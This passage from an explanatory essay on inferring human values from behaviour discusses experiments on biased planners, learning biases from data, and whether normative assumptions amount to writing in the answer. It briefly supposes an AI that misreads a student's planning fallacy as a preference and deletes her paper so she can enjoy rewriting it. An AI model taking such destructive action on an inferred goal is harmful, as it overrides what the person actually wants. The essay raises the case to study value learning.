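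They compared the program's inferences with people's in three experiments:

- **Known preference.** The 120 participants had already seen the walker choose the café twice and knew that the walker had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the first walk and avoiding temptation for the second.
- **No background information.** Participants wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for the first walk and 40 for the second. The program and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk. Both favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation.
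- **Three walks.** The walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability to a preference for the café, and 54% of the 50 participants thought the same. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts.

The third result is weaker than it looks. The margin of error on the 54% is 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. Also, the 59% is one program's degree of confidence, not a share of people.

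More importantly, the experiments tested whether the program agreed with human observers. The walkers were only drawings on a map, so they had no real preferences for the program to get right. In effect, Evans and colleagues tested whether they had given the program the same normative assumptions that people use. They name finding a standard other than agreement with people as a priority for later work. They assume, for example, that the walker's values are her utilities before discounting. Someone who thinks living for the moment is a good way to live could reject that assumption and conclude from the same walks that she wants doughnuts whenever they are close.

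A list of biases also fails when it leaves out the relevant one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. The student underestimated the work, a common bias called the planning fallacy. A program that allowed only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI acting on this inference could delete the paper so the student can enjoy writing it again.

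### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner without a list of biases. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training can adjust the network until its policies match the demonstrator's, and can also infer a reward function from a policy.

They first assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar situations. That restricts the planner, but it doesn't exclude reversed values. They therefore tried two alternative additions:

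- **Some known rewards.** The program knows what the demonstrator wanted in some tasks. It learns the planner from those, then uses it to infer rewards in the others.
- **A near-optimal start.** The program knows none of the rewards, but assumes that the demonstrator plans fairly well. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

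The tests used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six of the 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator chose without random noise: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, and one that was overconfident and one that was underconfident about where its moves would take it. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and in the known-rewards version, 7,000 came with their rewards. A method's score is the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner earns by pursuing the reward function the method inferred.

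| How the program models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learned without either addition | 3% | 3% | 3% |

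The last row is the most relevant to compression. Without either addition, the program recovered almost none of the available reward, yet it predicted behaviour better. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 64% with the near-optimal start. The exact planner predicted only 26% of those actions but recovered 98% of the available reward. (High accuracy is difficult in these grids because several actions are often equally good.) Choosing the method that best predicted behaviour would therefore have selected nearly worthless rewards.

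Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner can work better than assuming the wrong one, but that the loss from using an approximate network outweighs the gain. They recommend a middle ground between learning from data and building in known biases. In their table, the loss outweighs the gain only for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner does better by about 9 points. For noisy demonstrators, the learned planners do far better because the exact planner doesn't account for noise. A fairer comparison would include an exact planner that accounts for noise.

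All the demonstrators were simulated, as the team acknowledges, and real people may have different biases in different tasks. The known-rewards method also needs someone to decide what the demonstrator wanted in the first 7,000 cases. In a simulation the researchers can look this up, but to decide what Joan or Martin wanted, they would need a normative assumption.

### Common sense about people

Both experiments are old by machine learning standards. More recent work includes the 2026 extension to people who are still learning, and the attempt by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues to guide people to express preferences that fit the assumed model. If that attempt works, the assumption becomes more accurate for preferences expressed under such guidance, but not for records of how people behaved beforehand.

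De Font-Reaulx argues for using what we already know about a person's values. His example is Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. If we know that he hates anchovies, the second explanation is more likely. We often recognise a friend's mistakes this way, but we must already have some reliable knowledge of the friend's values.

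A language model could supply much of that common sense. Its training text is full of people explaining one another's behaviour, with remarks such as "she meant to call but lost track of time". In the Inverse Constitutional AI experiments, a model without a constitution predicted fairly well which answers people prefer, though that is not evidence about which of their choices are mistakes.

In Martin's case, such a model might estimate that forgetting to run is 100 times as common as both hating running and being unable to resist a phone. That would favour the first account by log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The two accounts were equally long in our 32-word vocabulary, so this difference would decide between them.

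A machine can learn from text what people *call* a mistake, because that is a fact about their behaviour, but to conclude that something *is* a mistake, it must also assume that such judgements are usually right. This short assumption covers many cases, but it also brings in any prejudice that most writers share, and it works worst for unusual people. If Martin really is the rare person who can't resist his phone, common sense about forgetful runners will lead the machine to the wrong conclusion.

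### Is this just writing in the answer?

| Source of the assumption | What it assumes | What it excludes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people say | They know their wishes and report them sincerely | Accounts that make their statements false | Politeness, self-deception and unnoticed biases |
| Mental models | Inner comparisons are preferences, and we can tell what they refer to | Accounts that fit the behaviour but not the thinking | Wrong labels and poor guesses about unfamiliar situations |
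| A list of biases | The list covers the important ones | Reading a listed bias as a value | Biases missing from the list become values |
| Some known rewards | Those rewards are right, and people plan alike across tasks | Planners that fail on the known tasks | Biases that vary between tasks |
| A near-optimal start | People plan fairly well, and alike across tasks | Reversed and empty values, in most cases | Large, consistent mistakes become values |
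| Common sense from text | Shared judgements about people are usually right | Accounts that most people would find absurd | Shared prejudices and unusual people |

If we add enough assumptions to get a sensible answer, we may simply have put that answer in ourselves. Armstrong raised this worry in a discussion of his post on assigning values to humans. A commenter had described picking up a knife in the kitchen. He could have stabbed himself, but he made a sandwich. He argued that this was reason enough to reject both the anti-rational account, on which he wanted to be stabbed, and the indifferent account, on which he had no preference.

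Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but argued, as in his debate with Kokotajlo, that excluding all the wrong ones amounts to "hand-crafting" the right one in full. The commenter replied that a single test excludes a large group of harmful reward functions at once, and that more tests would shrink the remaining share.

I think the commenter is right that an assumption's length is a poor guide to how much it excludes. The near-optimal start takes one sentence to state, and in Shah and colleagues' grids it raised the score from 3% to 86%. The program worked out from the demonstrators' behaviour which squares they wanted to reach, without anyone specifying them. However, Armstrong asked for explicit constraints, which are much harder to write for human life than for a grid with seven important squares.

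A plausible constraint can also be false. The commenter suggested that people must be much better than chance at getting what they want, which is close to the assumption in Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness. Another participant asked what would happen if, for reasons we don't yet understand, human actions were making a dystopia more likely than random actions would. A machine that relied on the assumption might then conclude that we want the dystopia.

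The amount we have to write in could still be small. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the intended pair took 1,000 bits more than the policy if Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture was true. That is 200 words in the 32-word vocabulary, which anyone could write by hand in a few minutes. But we don't know which 200 words are right, and if we chose the wrong ones, they would fit the person's behaviour just as well.
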